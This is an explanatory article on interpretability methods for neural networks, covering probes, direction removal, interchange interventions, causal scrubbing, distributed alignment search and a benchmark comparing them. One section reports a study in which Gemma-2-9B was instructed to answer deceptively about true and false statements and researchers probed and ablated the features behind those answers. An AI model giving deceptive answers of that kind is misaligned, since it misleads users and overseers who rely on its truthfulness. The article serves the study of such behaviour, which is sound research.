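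The probe result is weaker evidence that the network ignores rule violations. Sudoku probes trained for the same variable with different random seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Projecting out one of two such directions leaves the other with about 70% of its length, so much of the information may still be readable. For several maze variables in the high-level state, the similarity was below 0.2. In the low-level maze state, MLP probes outperformed linear ones by up to 17.4 points, which suggests that some of the information was in a form no linear projection would remove. The experiment shows that the network can do without these particular directions, but it may still use the variables.

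### Taking a truth probe apart

Even when a probe's direction affects the output, only part of it may be responsible. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging whether factual statements were true or false. A probe at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Projecting out the probe's direction changed the model's answer on 18% of statements, so the model used something along that direction.

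The 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) were ranked in two ways. One ranking measured how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's. The other measured how much a small change in the feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

The researchers then subtracted groups of features from the hidden state. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so garbled output didn't cause the flips. Larger changes to the hidden state didn't explain them either, since the 16 features closest to the probe's direction made up 13.9% of its length and flipped about 6% of answers, while 16 shared features made up 5.7% and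 flipped about 12%.

The 27% figure came from removing 54 shared features and is the most favourable comparison. Across five repeated runs with 23 features, the rates were 10.5% for shared features and 5.9% for probe-only features. Choosing features on half of the data and testing them on the other half gave 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features. Shared features still had the higher rate, but the gap was much smaller.

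The flips also didn't make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, 90 answers changed, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The shared features affect which answer the model gives, but the experiment doesn't show that they produce the deception.

A feature's match with the probe's direction ignores how active the feature is. Tiwari and colleagues therefore also chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, which also depends on activity. Removing these flipped 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as removing the whole direction. The probe did contain information about what the model used, but its weights alone were a poor guide to it.

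### Steering without decoding

Networks also sometimes use what a probe cannot read. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task such as naming a country's capital. To get one, Nadaf averaged the hidden states over prompts that included worked examples, then subtracted the average over prompts without them. Adding a multiple of this vector to the hidden state often made the model do the task without examples.

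Nadaf compared steering with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to hidden states from earlier layers. A task counted as decodable if, at some layer, the correct answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for more than 10% of prompts. Of the 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models, ten were steerable but not decodable, and three were decodable but not steerable. On the capitals task in Llama-3.1-8B, steering at layer 4 reached 88% accuracy, while the logit lens never exceeded 5.6%.

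MLP probes, which are more powerful decoders, could recover the answer in five of the ten cases. No decoder that Nadaf tried succeeded in the other five. One of those five tasks was naming the colour of an object. MLP probes had the right colour in their top ten guesses more than 82% of the time, but control probes trained on shuffled labels did at least as well because there were so few colours to choose from.

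The explanation for these cases may be that the function vector acts more like an instruction to name the capital, which later layers then carry out. The decoders were used to look for an answer, such as "Paris", in runs without steering. Nadaf found that even vectors with over 90% steering accuracy did not correspond to sensible answer tokens.

Part of the gap may also come from the scoring. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, but the logit lens counted as successful only if it decoded the answer as the next token. And with only 60 to 95 examples per task, a failed MLP probe is weak evidence that the answer was absent. The results do show that a decoder's failure does not rule out a causal role for a hidden state.

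### What a null result leaves open

Suppose a researcher projects S out of the adder's hidden state at the last token and every answer stays the same. The network may not use S, or it may have a second copy at an earlier token, which a later attention block can move to the last token. Removing S at every position and in several layers would test for a second copy.

The removal may also have been incomplete. A linear projection removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers may be able to use information that is encoded non-linearly. Training a new probe on the altered states is a useful check, although an MLP probe might recover 12 by adding 7 and 5 itself.

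Damage to other information usually makes a variable look more important than it is, but it can also hide a real effect. Elazar and colleagues repeated their test with the words BERT had to predict hidden from it, as they mostly are in its training. Removing grammatical relations cut its accuracy at predicting words from 57% to 4.7%, and so did removing random directions. With so little accuracy left in either case, the comparison couldn't show whether BERT used grammatical relations.

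The effects of different features can also cancel out. In Gemma, removing the top 96 shared features flipped 31% of answers, but removing all 126 flipped only 10%, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. Counting flips can miss smaller effects. If the model gives "True" a much higher logit than any other answer, an intervention may narrow that gap without changing the answer, so researchers should also measure the change in the logits.

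A null result is most informative when a new probe can no longer find the variable, other properties are still readable, and a larger intervention at the same place does change the output. Rodrigues and Kang met the last condition by setting the whole state to zero, which ruled out that they were intervening somewhere that didn't affect the output.

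## How is a network compared with a causal model?

Removing S from a hidden state can show that a network uses S, but not how. Geiger and colleagues make this point about removal experiments in general. To find out how the network uses S, researchers have to give S a specific new value and check whether the answer changes by the right amount. They need a hidden state in which S has that value, and the simplest way to get one is to run the network on a different input.

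### Copying a value from another run

An interchange intervention replaces part of a hidden state in one run with its value from another. The base input is the one whose run researchers change, and the source input supplies the value. The whole test has five steps:

1. Write a causal model of the task, such as S = *a* + *b* followed by O = S + *c*.
2. Propose an alignment, which matches each variable of interest with a part of the network's hidden states.
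3. Run the network on the source input and save the aligned part.
4. Run the network on the base input, overwrite the aligned part with the saved value, and let the remaining layers finish.
5. Make the same swap in the causal model and compare the two outputs.

The second step involves guesswork, because a large network has a huge number of possible alignments. The Stanford AI Lab describes using probes to narrow them down, since a part of the network is a more promising match for S if a probe can decode S from it.

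Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 7). In the causal model that goes through S, the source run gives S = 9, and putting this value into the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. In the model that goes through T = *b* + *c*, the source run gives T = 12, and the base run then gives 1 + 12 = 13. Both predictions differ from the correct answers without a swap, which are 6 for the base and 16 for the source. The swapped part of the network behaves like S if the network answers 12 and like T if it answers 13.

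A single swap can therefore distinguish these two methods, but it doesn't rule out every other possibility. The table shows what an adder would output if the swapped part carried some of the three numbers and the rest of the network supplied the others. The last column uses a different source.

| What the swapped part carries | Answer with source (4, 5, 7) | Answer with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
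| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |
| *a* | 9 | 7 |
| *b* | 9 | 8 |
| *c* | 10 | 10 |
| *a* and *b*, as S does | 12 | 9 |
| *a* and *c* | 13 | 11 |
| *b* and *c*, as T does | 13 | 12 |
| All three | 16 | 13 |

With the first source, an answer of 13 could mean that the part carries *b* and *c* or that it carries *a* and *c*, because *a* and *b* both rise by 3. With the second source, the three numbers rise by 1, 2 and 4, so all eight answers are different.

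Even an answer of 9 in the last column doesn't show that the network has already added *a* and *b*. The part could hold the two numbers separately, and a later layer could add them to give the same answer. Researchers could check by copying smaller pieces of the part. If copying one piece gives 7, that piece carries *a* alone.

Unlike removal, a swap inserts only values that the network produced on a real input. The resulting hidden state can still be unusual, because other parts of it may reflect the base input's *a* and *b*.

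The copying is the same operation as activation patching, and Geiger and colleagues propose using the two terms as synonyms. Many patching experiments only test whether the output changes. The test described here also needs a causal model to predict what the new output should be.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Let N be the network, H the causal model, and P the part of the network aligned with S. For a base input *x* and a source input *x*′, the prediction is:

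N(*x*, with P set to P(*x*′)) = H(*x*, with S set to S(*x*′))

The left side is the network's output on *x* after P takes the value it had on *x*′. The right side is the causal model's output after the same swap. If the causal model and the alignment are both right, the equation must hold for every pair of inputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tested swaps for which it does hold:

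IIA = swaps after which the two outputs match / swaps tested

If the base and the source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy. When the inputs differ, a network can have perfect ordinary accuracy but a low IIA. For example, an adder that computes its answer through T would have a low IIA if researchers tested it against S.

In this test, a vector gets its meaning from the input that produced it. The value of P on (4, 5, 7) stands for S = 9 because the causal model computes S = 9 for that input, so nobody has to work out which vectors stand for 9. Geiger and colleagues note that S could not be aligned with P if two inputs with different values of S produced exactly the same value of P, because that value would have to stand for both.

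### Swaps that cannot change the answer

IIA can look high because many of the swaps were easy to pass. Suppose a researcher tests 100 swaps and 92 succeed, for an IIA of 92%. In 40 of the 100, the causal model predicts no change in the answer, perhaps because S has the same value in the base and the source. If the network passed all 40, it passed only 52 of the 60 swaps that should have changed the answer, or about 87%.

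A part of the network that had no effect on the output would also pass those 40 swaps, as long as the network answered the base inputs correctly. The baseline is therefore 40% for the 92% figure and zero for the 87% figure.

The share of uninformative swaps varies a lot between variables. For the digit adder, it depends on how often two random inputs give a variable the same value. The third row of the table uses the formula that Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to evaluate, with each letter true half the time.

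| Intermediate variable | Random swaps that should not change the answer |
|---|---|
| S = *a* + *b*, with digits from 0 to 9 | 6.7% |
| Whether *a* + *b* is at least 10 | 50.5% |
| "A and B", in "(A and B) or C" | 81.3% |

The last figure is so high because most swaps leave the answer unchanged. When C is true in the base input, the formula is true whatever value the swap gives to "A and B". When C is false, the answer stays the same if "A and B" has the same value in both inputs, which happens in ten cases out of sixteen. A hidden state with no role in the computation would score 81% on "A and B" and 7% on S, so an IIA of 85% would be weak evidence for "A and B" and strong evidence for S. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing pairs for which the predicted answer differs from the base answer, or by reporting the two kinds of swap separately.

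Reporting the uninformative pairs separately is better than discarding them, because they can reveal that the swapped part carries more than S, the sum of the first two numbers. With base (1, 8, 3) and source (4, 5, 7), S is 9 in both, so the answer should stay at 12 after the swap. If the part also carries the third number, *c*, the network will answer 16.

### Exact, constructive and approximate abstraction

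The theory behind these tests is older than their use on language models. In 2017 Rubenstein and colleagues studied when two causal models with different levels of detail are consistent descriptions of the same system. Their answer, called an exact transformation, uses two translations. One, written τ, turns a complete state of the detailed model into a state of the simpler one. The other, written ω, turns interventions on the detailed model into interventions on the simpler one. For every intervention *i* that ω can translate, this equation must hold:

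τ(state of the detailed model after *i*) = state of the simpler model after ω(*i*)

The equation means that intervening first and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention first and then carrying it out on the simpler model. It covers every variable in the simpler model, including the intermediate ones.

An exact transformation can still be hard to call an explanation, since a variable in the simpler model might depend partly on every variable in the detailed one. Constructive abstraction, which Beckers and Halpern formulated explicitly in 2019, also requires each variable in the simpler model to have its own set of detailed variables, with no overlap between sets. Their examples show that some exact transformations fail this requirement.

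Geiger and colleagues divide the construction into three operations. The first ignores variables in the detailed model that match nothing in the simpler one. The second merges each remaining set of variables, such as the neurons that together hold S, into a single variable. The third merges values that correspond to the same value in the simpler model. In the adder, the hidden states for (7, 5) and (6, 6) may be different vectors, but both count as S = 12. Because of this third operation, an adder that stores *a* and *b* separately can still pass the test for S.

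A small network with hand-set weights matches its causal model exactly. The network takes two pairs of shapes, each shape a triangle, square or pentagon, and outputs whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching shapes or both contain different ones. The causal model has one intermediate variable for whether the first pair matches and another for the second. Four neurons in the first hidden layer correspond to the first variable, and four others to the second.

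There are 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping one variable, and 81³ = 531,441 when each variable gets its own source. The network and the causal model agree on all of them. Researchers can check every combination in a network this small, but can only test a sample in a language model.

Another difficulty is that one neuron in a trained network often helps represent several variables, so the sets of neurons for different variables overlap. The general theory that Geiger and colleagues published in 2025 handles this by first describing the hidden state in new coordinates. A variable can then match a direction or a learned subspace instead of a set of neurons.

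The equation also rarely holds in every case for a trained network. The same theory therefore defines approximate abstraction, which requires choosing how to score the match between two states, which interventions to test and how often, and how to combine the scores. IIA scores each swap 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, then averages the scores. A 2019 version by Beckers and colleagues used the largest mismatch instead.

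These choices can make the same network look better or worse. If the only interventions are ordinary changes of input, the faulty adder that drops the tens digit of S gives the right answer on 55% of inputs, with an average error of 4.5 and a largest error of 10. Geiger and colleagues suggest that safety may require a perfectly faithful explanation for some kinds of input, while a looser match is enough for others. An average over all inputs could hide failures on the inputs that need a perfectly faithful explanation.

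A perfect IIA doesn't always establish an exact abstraction either, because it compares only the outputs. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, explain that success on every possible swap establishes an exact abstraction when the causal model has one intermediate variable. If it has several, the causal model can include steps that the network doesn't perform, as long as those steps don't affect the output.

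### The first tests on language inference

Geiger, Richardson and Potts introduced interchange interventions in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (2020), a study of BERT. BERT's task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They built 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, where one word is more general than the other. For example, if children are holding flowers, they are holding plants. "Not" reverses the inference, so if they are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers. In 1,202 of the pairs, "not" applied to the changed word.

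After training on a standard dataset, BERT was right on 94.4% of the pairs without "not" and only 2.2% of those with it. Guessing would get about half right, so BERT was reliably giving the answer that would have been correct without the "not". In this case, the outputs alone suggested what was going wrong. After further training on some of the negated sentences, BERT reached 90.0% on negated sentences with word pairs that it had not seen in that training.

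The researchers tested whether the improved BERT had learned a particular two-step method, which first finds the relation between the two changed words (the intermediate variable) and then reverses it if the sentences contain "not". They looked for the relation in 36 places: the hidden states at each of 12 layers for those two words and for a special token at the start of the input.

Linear probes recovered the relation with high accuracy and selectivity at 34 of the 36 places, all except the special token's first two layers. The probes therefore did little to narrow down where BERT might be using the relation. The researchers trained and scored the probes on the same examples, but used control tasks to check for memorisation.

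Testing every pair of examples at all 36 places would have taken almost 300 million swaps. The researchers tested a random selection of pairs at each place and chose the most promising place, the third layer at the changed word in the second sentence. They then tested every pair there, which took about 7 million swaps.

They looked for groups of examples within which every swap had the effect the causal model predicted, instead of reporting an IIA. The four largest groups had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, together about 9% of the dataset. The largest group involved only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words, so its examples were related in meaning rather than randomly selected.

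Uninformative swaps could have produced much larger groups. Each word relation accounts for half of the dataset, and if the chosen hidden state had no effect, all the examples with the same relation that BERT answered correctly would pass every swap. The researchers therefore accepted only groups that contained both relations, so that some swaps had to reverse the answer.

They also calculated that, if swaps affected the answer at random, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would be below 10⁻⁸. This rules out coincidence if the result for each pair is independent of the others. But swaps between similar sentences probably tend to succeed or fail together, which would make large groups much more likely than they calculated.

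The interventions still gave information that the probes could not. Swapping the hidden state at one place reversed BERT's answer when the two-step method predicted a reversal and left it unchanged otherwise. The interventions also showed that the evidence was limited, because the swaps matched the method completely only within small groups of examples, while the probes could read the relation across the dataset. The other 91% of examples might follow the method too. The swaps could have missed this if BERT stores the relation in different places for different sentences, or in only part of the hidden state, and the search for groups could have missed larger ones.

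In 2021 Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the approach to harder sentences that combined negation with quantifiers such as "every" and "some" and with modifiers such as "stale". Their causal model was a tree that computed the relations between words first, then between phrases, and finally between the sentences. BERT's internal computation matched parts of this tree, but a simpler network showed no such structure.

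BERT had a test accuracy of about 90%, and the swaps indicated that it only partly represented the relation between corresponding phrases, such as "stale bread" and "bread". *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) hypothesized that BERT would solve the task perfectly if training made it represent this relation fully. The partial match alone doesn't establish that, because BERT might have made its mistakes at a different step or on examples where the phrase relation was intact.

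### Causal scrubbing

Chan and colleagues proposed a related test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. It also copies hidden states between runs, but uses only sources that should leave the answer unchanged. For the base input (1, 2, 3), S is 3, so the source for the part aligned with S must also have *a* + *b* = 3. The input (3, 0, 7) meets this condition, so the network should still answer 6.

At the same time, causal scrubbing replaces the value of every part that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with that part's value on a random input. The test then measures how much of its original performance the network keeps. If a researcher has aligned S with a part that does nothing, the part that carries S will also get a random value, and performance will fall. The method can therefore reject a wrong alignment even though the causal model never predicts a change in the answer.

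The causal model has a smaller role here than in an interchange intervention, because it selects the sources but nobody intervenes on it. Geiger and colleagues conclude that causal scrubbing does not establish a correspondence between interventions on the network and on the causal model. Causal scrubbing can show that the proposed structure is enough to preserve the behavior, but it doesn't test what would happen if S were set to 9.

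Jenner and colleagues give examples where the two methods disagree. Causal scrubbing always accepts a hypothesis that carries the whole input forward. In the adder, this hypothesis aligns some part P with all three numbers (*a*, *b*, *c*). Any source must then match the base on all three, so the source and base are the same input and the swap changes nothing. An interchange intervention can reject the hypothesis. If P carries only S, copying P from (4, 5, 7) into (1, 2, 3) gives 12, while the hypothesis predicts 16.

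Their example in the other direction is a network with five identical units. Each checks whether a number lies between 5 and 10, and the network answers by majority vote. In a false causal model of this network, two of the units check only that the number is at least 5, two check only that it is at most 10, and one checks both. The model answers yes if at least four checks succeed.

Swapping one unit at a time cannot reveal that this causal model differs from the network, because one swap never changes the output of either. In the network, the other four units outvote the swapped one, and the causal model's threshold has the same effect. Swapping two units can reveal the difference. If the base input is 7 and both of the supposed "at least 5" units take their values from an input of 1, three units in the network still vote yes, so the network outputs yes. The causal model has only three successful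 checks, so it outputs no.

Causal scrubbing also rejects the false model. Suppose the possible inputs are 1, 7 and 18. Under the causal model, 18 is a suitable source for an "at least 5" unit when the base is 7, because both numbers are at least 5. But the real unit outputs no on 18. After scrubbing, the network outputs yes for 7 in only 11 of 16 cases, instead of all 16.

The false model would have passed early interchange experiments, which swapped one variable at a time, but later versions allow several swaps at once. Causal scrubbing can mix values from still more inputs, because it can give the same unit different values on different paths through the network. It may therefore catch errors that ordinary swaps miss. However, the computation needed for a single scrubbed run can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis, while the computation for an ordinary swap grows linearly.

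The two methods also score errors differently. IIA checks each swap separately, so every wrong answer lowers the score. Causal scrubbing compares average performance before and after scrubbing, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, as Jenner and colleagues point out. If scrubbing made an adder fail on some inputs and corrected as many earlier mistakes on others, its average accuracy would not change, even though the hypothesis was wrong about both groups of inputs.

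## How is a variable found when it is spread over many neurons?

An interchange intervention copies part of a hidden state, so researchers have to choose which part. The simplest choice is a set of neurons, which are the individual numbers in the hidden state. But training doesn't force a network to store each variable in separate neurons. The network may store a variable along a direction that mixes many neurons, in which case no set of neurons isolates it.

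Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the network uses their sum as one variable and their difference as another. The base state is (3, 1), with a sum of 4 and a difference of 2. The source state is (0, 2), with a sum of 2 and a difference of −2. A swap that changes only the sum has to produce a state with the source's sum of 2 and the base's difference of 2.

| Part copied from the source | Swapped state | Sum | Difference |
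|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| Second neuron | (3, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Both neurons | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 |
| The part along the direction (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |

Copying one neuron from the source to the base gives a sum that neither input had. Copying both gives the source's sum but also copies its difference. Only a swap along the direction (1, 1) takes the sum from the source and keeps the difference from the base.

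### Swapping along a direction

To make this kind of swap, researchers use a matrix Q whose rows are the directions to copy. The rows are orthonormal, which means that each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. If r_base and r_source are the two hidden states, the swapped state is:

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

Multiplying a state by QᵀQ keeps only the part that lies along the rows of Q, and multiplying it by I − QᵀQ keeps the rest. In the example, Q has one row, (0.71, 0.71), which is (1, 1) scaled to length 1, so multiplying by QᵀQ replaces both numbers in a state with their average. The source (0, 2) becomes (1, 1). The base (3, 1) becomes (2, 2), leaving (1, −1). Adding the source's (1, 1) to the base's (1, −1) gives (2, 0).

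When Q has one row, the first term is the same projection that researchers use to remove a probe's direction, and the second term adds the source run's value along that direction. With *k* rows, the swap copies a *k*-dimensional subspace. If each row picks out a single neuron, the swap is an ordinary swap of neurons.

### Learning which direction to swap

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns Q from examples. Each example consists of a base input, a source input and the answer that the causal model gives after the swap. For the causal model that goes through S, the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7) have the target answer 12. DAS runs the network with the swapped state and adjusts Q to minimise the cross-entropy loss over N examples:

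L(Q) = −(1/N) Σ_i log P(target answer_i | base input_i, after the swap)

If the rows of Q point in unhelpful directions, the network still outputs 6 and the loss is high. Gradient descent turns the rows towards directions that make 12 more likely. The network's weights stay frozen, so DAS can only use effects that the later layers already produce. Researchers then measure the IIA of the learned alignment, preferably on new pairs of inputs.

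Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a network of two neurons. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs yes only if both are 1. The neurons' values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so (0, 1) becomes (−0.34, 0.94) and (1, 1) becomes (0.60, 1.28). The network outputs yes if the two values add up to more than 1.8, which is correct for all four input pairs.

Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Giving the base the source's first input should change the answer to yes, but copying the first neuron gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the answer is still no. This failure would be easy to miss, because copying the first neuron works for the other 15 of the 16 combinations of base and source, and changing nothing works for 12. No other choice of neurons passes every swap either, so a researcher who tried only neurons would wrongly reject the causal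 model. Undoing the 20-degree rotation before the swap gives the right answer for all 16.

A linear probe also learns directions in a frozen network, but researchers train it to predict a label, such as the value of S, from the hidden state. They train DAS to produce the right change in the network's behaviour. If a network stores a value that it doesn't use, as the tiny adder did with *a* + *b*, a probe can still predict the value, but swapping it cannot reduce the DAS loss. Unlike a probe, DAS needs a causal model that predicts an answer for every swap, and each training step has to run the later layers of the network.

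### The first results

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects are alike. This time they trained the network instead of setting its weights by hand, and the trained network made no mistakes on new objects. They compared three causal models, and the table gives the best IIA at any layer for each, with DAS and with a search over groups of neurons.

| Intermediate variables | DAS | Search over neurons |
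|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Which object comes first | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Chance is about 0.5, so someone who searched only over neurons might have concluded that the network barely represented whether the pairs matched. The DAS scores are somewhat inflated, because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the same swaps used to train the alignment. DAS didn't work for every causal model. It stayed close to chance for the identity of the first object. Its IIA for the model with both matches fell from 1.00 at the first layer to at most 0.67 at the second and 0.53 at the third, probably because the network had by then combined the two matches into an answer.

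As with S in the adder, the swapped subspace might hold the inputs separately instead of the result. To check this with DAS, Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside the subspace to see whether a smaller piece of it carried the identity of the first object alone. The second rotation reached an IIA of only 0.51, so the subspace seems to hold the result of the comparison and not the objects.

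The same check gave the opposite result for BERT. The task used the sentence pairs from the 2020 study of negation, and BERT solved it perfectly after training. At layer 9, DAS found subspaces for the negation and for the relation between the two words with an IIA of 1.00. But smaller parts of the relation's subspace carried the identity of a single word with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. BERT had stored the two words separately, so a later computation must have compared them.

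They also ran DAS on untrained networks that answered at chance. DAS could not raise the IIA when these networks had few neurons, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because it then had more random structure to search through.

### Choosing the size and the place

A researcher using DAS must choose how many directions to swap and where in the network to swap them. Sometimes the variable suggests how many to swap. For example, Li and colleagues used one direction for each yes-or-no variable in their logical formula. But if a hidden state has 1,024 numbers, the researcher could swap anywhere from 1 to 1,024 directions, and trying only a few of these options could miss the right one.

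Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size during training. It rotates the hidden state and gives the *i*-th number in the rotated state a weight between 0 and 1:

m_i = sigmoid((i − b₁) / β) × sigmoid((b₂ − i) / β)

The sigmoid function is close to 0 for very negative numbers and close to 1 for very positive ones, so the weight m_i is high between the boundaries b₁ and b₂ and low outside them. The swapped state takes a share m_i of the i-th number from the source and the rest from the base. With boundaries at 0 and 10 and β = 2, the eighth number has a weight of 0.72 and the twelfth has 0.27. These partial weights let gradient descent move the boundaries gradually. Training reduces β towards zero, which pushes every weight towards 0 or 1, and in the final test each number comes entirely from one input.

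Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and asked Alpaca to say yes only if the amount was within the range. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. The researchers tested four causal models and compared each with a baseline of swaps that used a random rotation.

| What the causal model computes before the answer | Baseline IIA | Best IIA |
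|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | about 0.50 | 0.85 or more |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | about 0.50 | 0.85 or more |
| The midpoint of the range | about 0.60 | about 0.72 |
| The range itself, as a single variable | about 0.60 | about 0.72 |

If the range is $2 to $6 and the amount is $1.50, Alpaca should answer no. If a swap changes only whether the amount is above the lower limit, the answer should become yes, because $1.50 is below $6. Swaps like this produced the expected answer at least as often as Alpaca answered ordinary prompts correctly. An IIA can exceed ordinary accuracy because a swap sometimes moves the network into a state that leads to a better answer. The midpoint and single-range models scored only about halfway between their baseline and 0.85. The two successful models are compatible, because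 one is the other with a variable left out.

Boundless DAS still requires researchers to choose a layer and a token position. Wu and colleagues tried seven of Alpaca's 32 layers at every token from the amount onwards. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) shortens this search. It records how swaps at each candidate place change the network's output and how swaps of each variable change the causal model's output. It then matches places to variables with optimal transport, which pairs two collections so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Running DAS only at the best matches made it about 3.6 times faster on binary addition and about 20 times faster on a multiple-choice task, with similar accuracy.

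### A common test for the methods

Success on a few chosen tasks doesn't show whether DAS is better than its alternatives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that compares several methods on the same models, tasks and causal variables. Some of its tasks are:

- **Multiple choice.** Questions have four options with letters. The causal model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Some questions only require reading a colour from the prompt, and others are school science questions from a dataset called ARC.
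- **RAVEL.** Prompts ask for a city's continent, country or language. Copying the continent from Tokyo should change the answer to "Paris is on the continent of" to Asia, but a question about the language of Paris should still get the answer French.
- **The carry digit.** The causal model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the 1. In 17 + 25 the carry is 1. Copying a carry of 0 from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32.
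- **Indirect object identification.** The model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The causal variables are the position and the identity of the repeated name, John.

In the multiple-choice tasks, some pairs of questions distinguish copying the correct answer's position from copying its letter. Suppose the base question has options E, F, G and H, with F correct, and the source question has options P, Q, R and S, with S correct. Copying the position from the source should make the model answer H, the fourth letter in the base, while copying the letter should make it answer S.

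One alternative to DAS learns a mask that marks which neurons to copy. The mask can also select SAE features or principal components, the directions along which hidden states vary most. The simplest method copies the whole vector. The table gives each method's average IIA, in per cent, over all layers of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, with the best layer's score in brackets.

| Method | Position, colour questions | Position, ARC | Continent, RAVEL | Carry digit |
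|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Mask over neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Mask over principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
| Mask over SAE features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest average in every column. Mueller and colleagues don't find this surprising, because DAS is the only one of these methods that uses the causal model to build its directions, while the others only select from existing ones. The more informative result is that selecting among SAE features worked no better than selecting among neurons.

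Copying the whole vector does badly on RAVEL because it changes the city's continent, country and language together, and half of the test prompts ask about an attribute that should stay the same. But it reached 100% at its best layer when the variable was the letter of the correct option. Late in the network, the hidden state at the last token already contains the answer, so a perfect score for an output variable is easy to get and explains little.

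As a baseline for these scores, Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, later tested random subspaces of the same size as those DAS used. These scored 33% on the position variable and 26% on the carry digit. The 33% probably comes from swaps that should not change the answer, because one of the three kinds of source question has different letters but the same correct position. If DAS passed all of those swaps, its 77% means it passed about two-thirds of the others.

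For indirect object identification, the benchmark tests GPT-2 small and measures the mean squared error in predicting the difference between the two names' logits. DAS had an error of 2.20 for position and 2.08 for identity, compared with 2.22 and 2.35 for the mask over neurons, so DAS had a clear advantage only for identity.

Mueller and colleagues discarded every example where the model got the base or source input wrong, so the scores describe how models reach correct answers. The scores are also averages, which can hide kinds of input where an alignment fails.

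### The missing carry digit

The results for the carry digit were poor with every method. In Gemma 2 2B, DAS averaged 31%, close to the 26% for a random subspace, and no method exceeded 44% at any layer. Llama did better, perhaps because it encodes a two-digit number as one token, while Gemma uses a token for each digit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have a carry variable, or may store it in a non-linear form that DAS cannot isolate.

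Non-linear methods have since improved the scores on other tasks, but not on this one. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which one team entered two variants of DAS. One variant passed the features through the tanh function, which squeezes every number to between −1 and 1. The other also added a small neural network during training.

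| Variable and model | DAS | With tanh | With tanh and a small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Llama | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country, Llama | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language, Llama | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Position, colour questions, Qwen 2.5 | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |
| Carry digit, Llama | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | not entered |

The gains on RAVEL were large, and the extra network added almost nothing to them. Arad and colleagues warn that the gains need more controls, because a flexible enough method could compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. One simple non-linear method brought no gain on the carry digit. This is some evidence that DAS's linearity isn't the only problem, but it comes from only that method.

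### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* used DAS to work out how the same Llama model adds, and it offers a different explanation. The researchers asked questions such as "What is six months after August?" and looked for three variables at the last token: the starting month, the number of months to add and the resulting month. Copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December.

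Just before the feed-forward block at layer 18, swapping either the starting month or the number to add succeeded more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while the IIA for the resulting month rose to 100%. The block therefore seems to combine the two inputs. The researchers trained DAS separately for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition, and the same change appeared at layer 18 each time.

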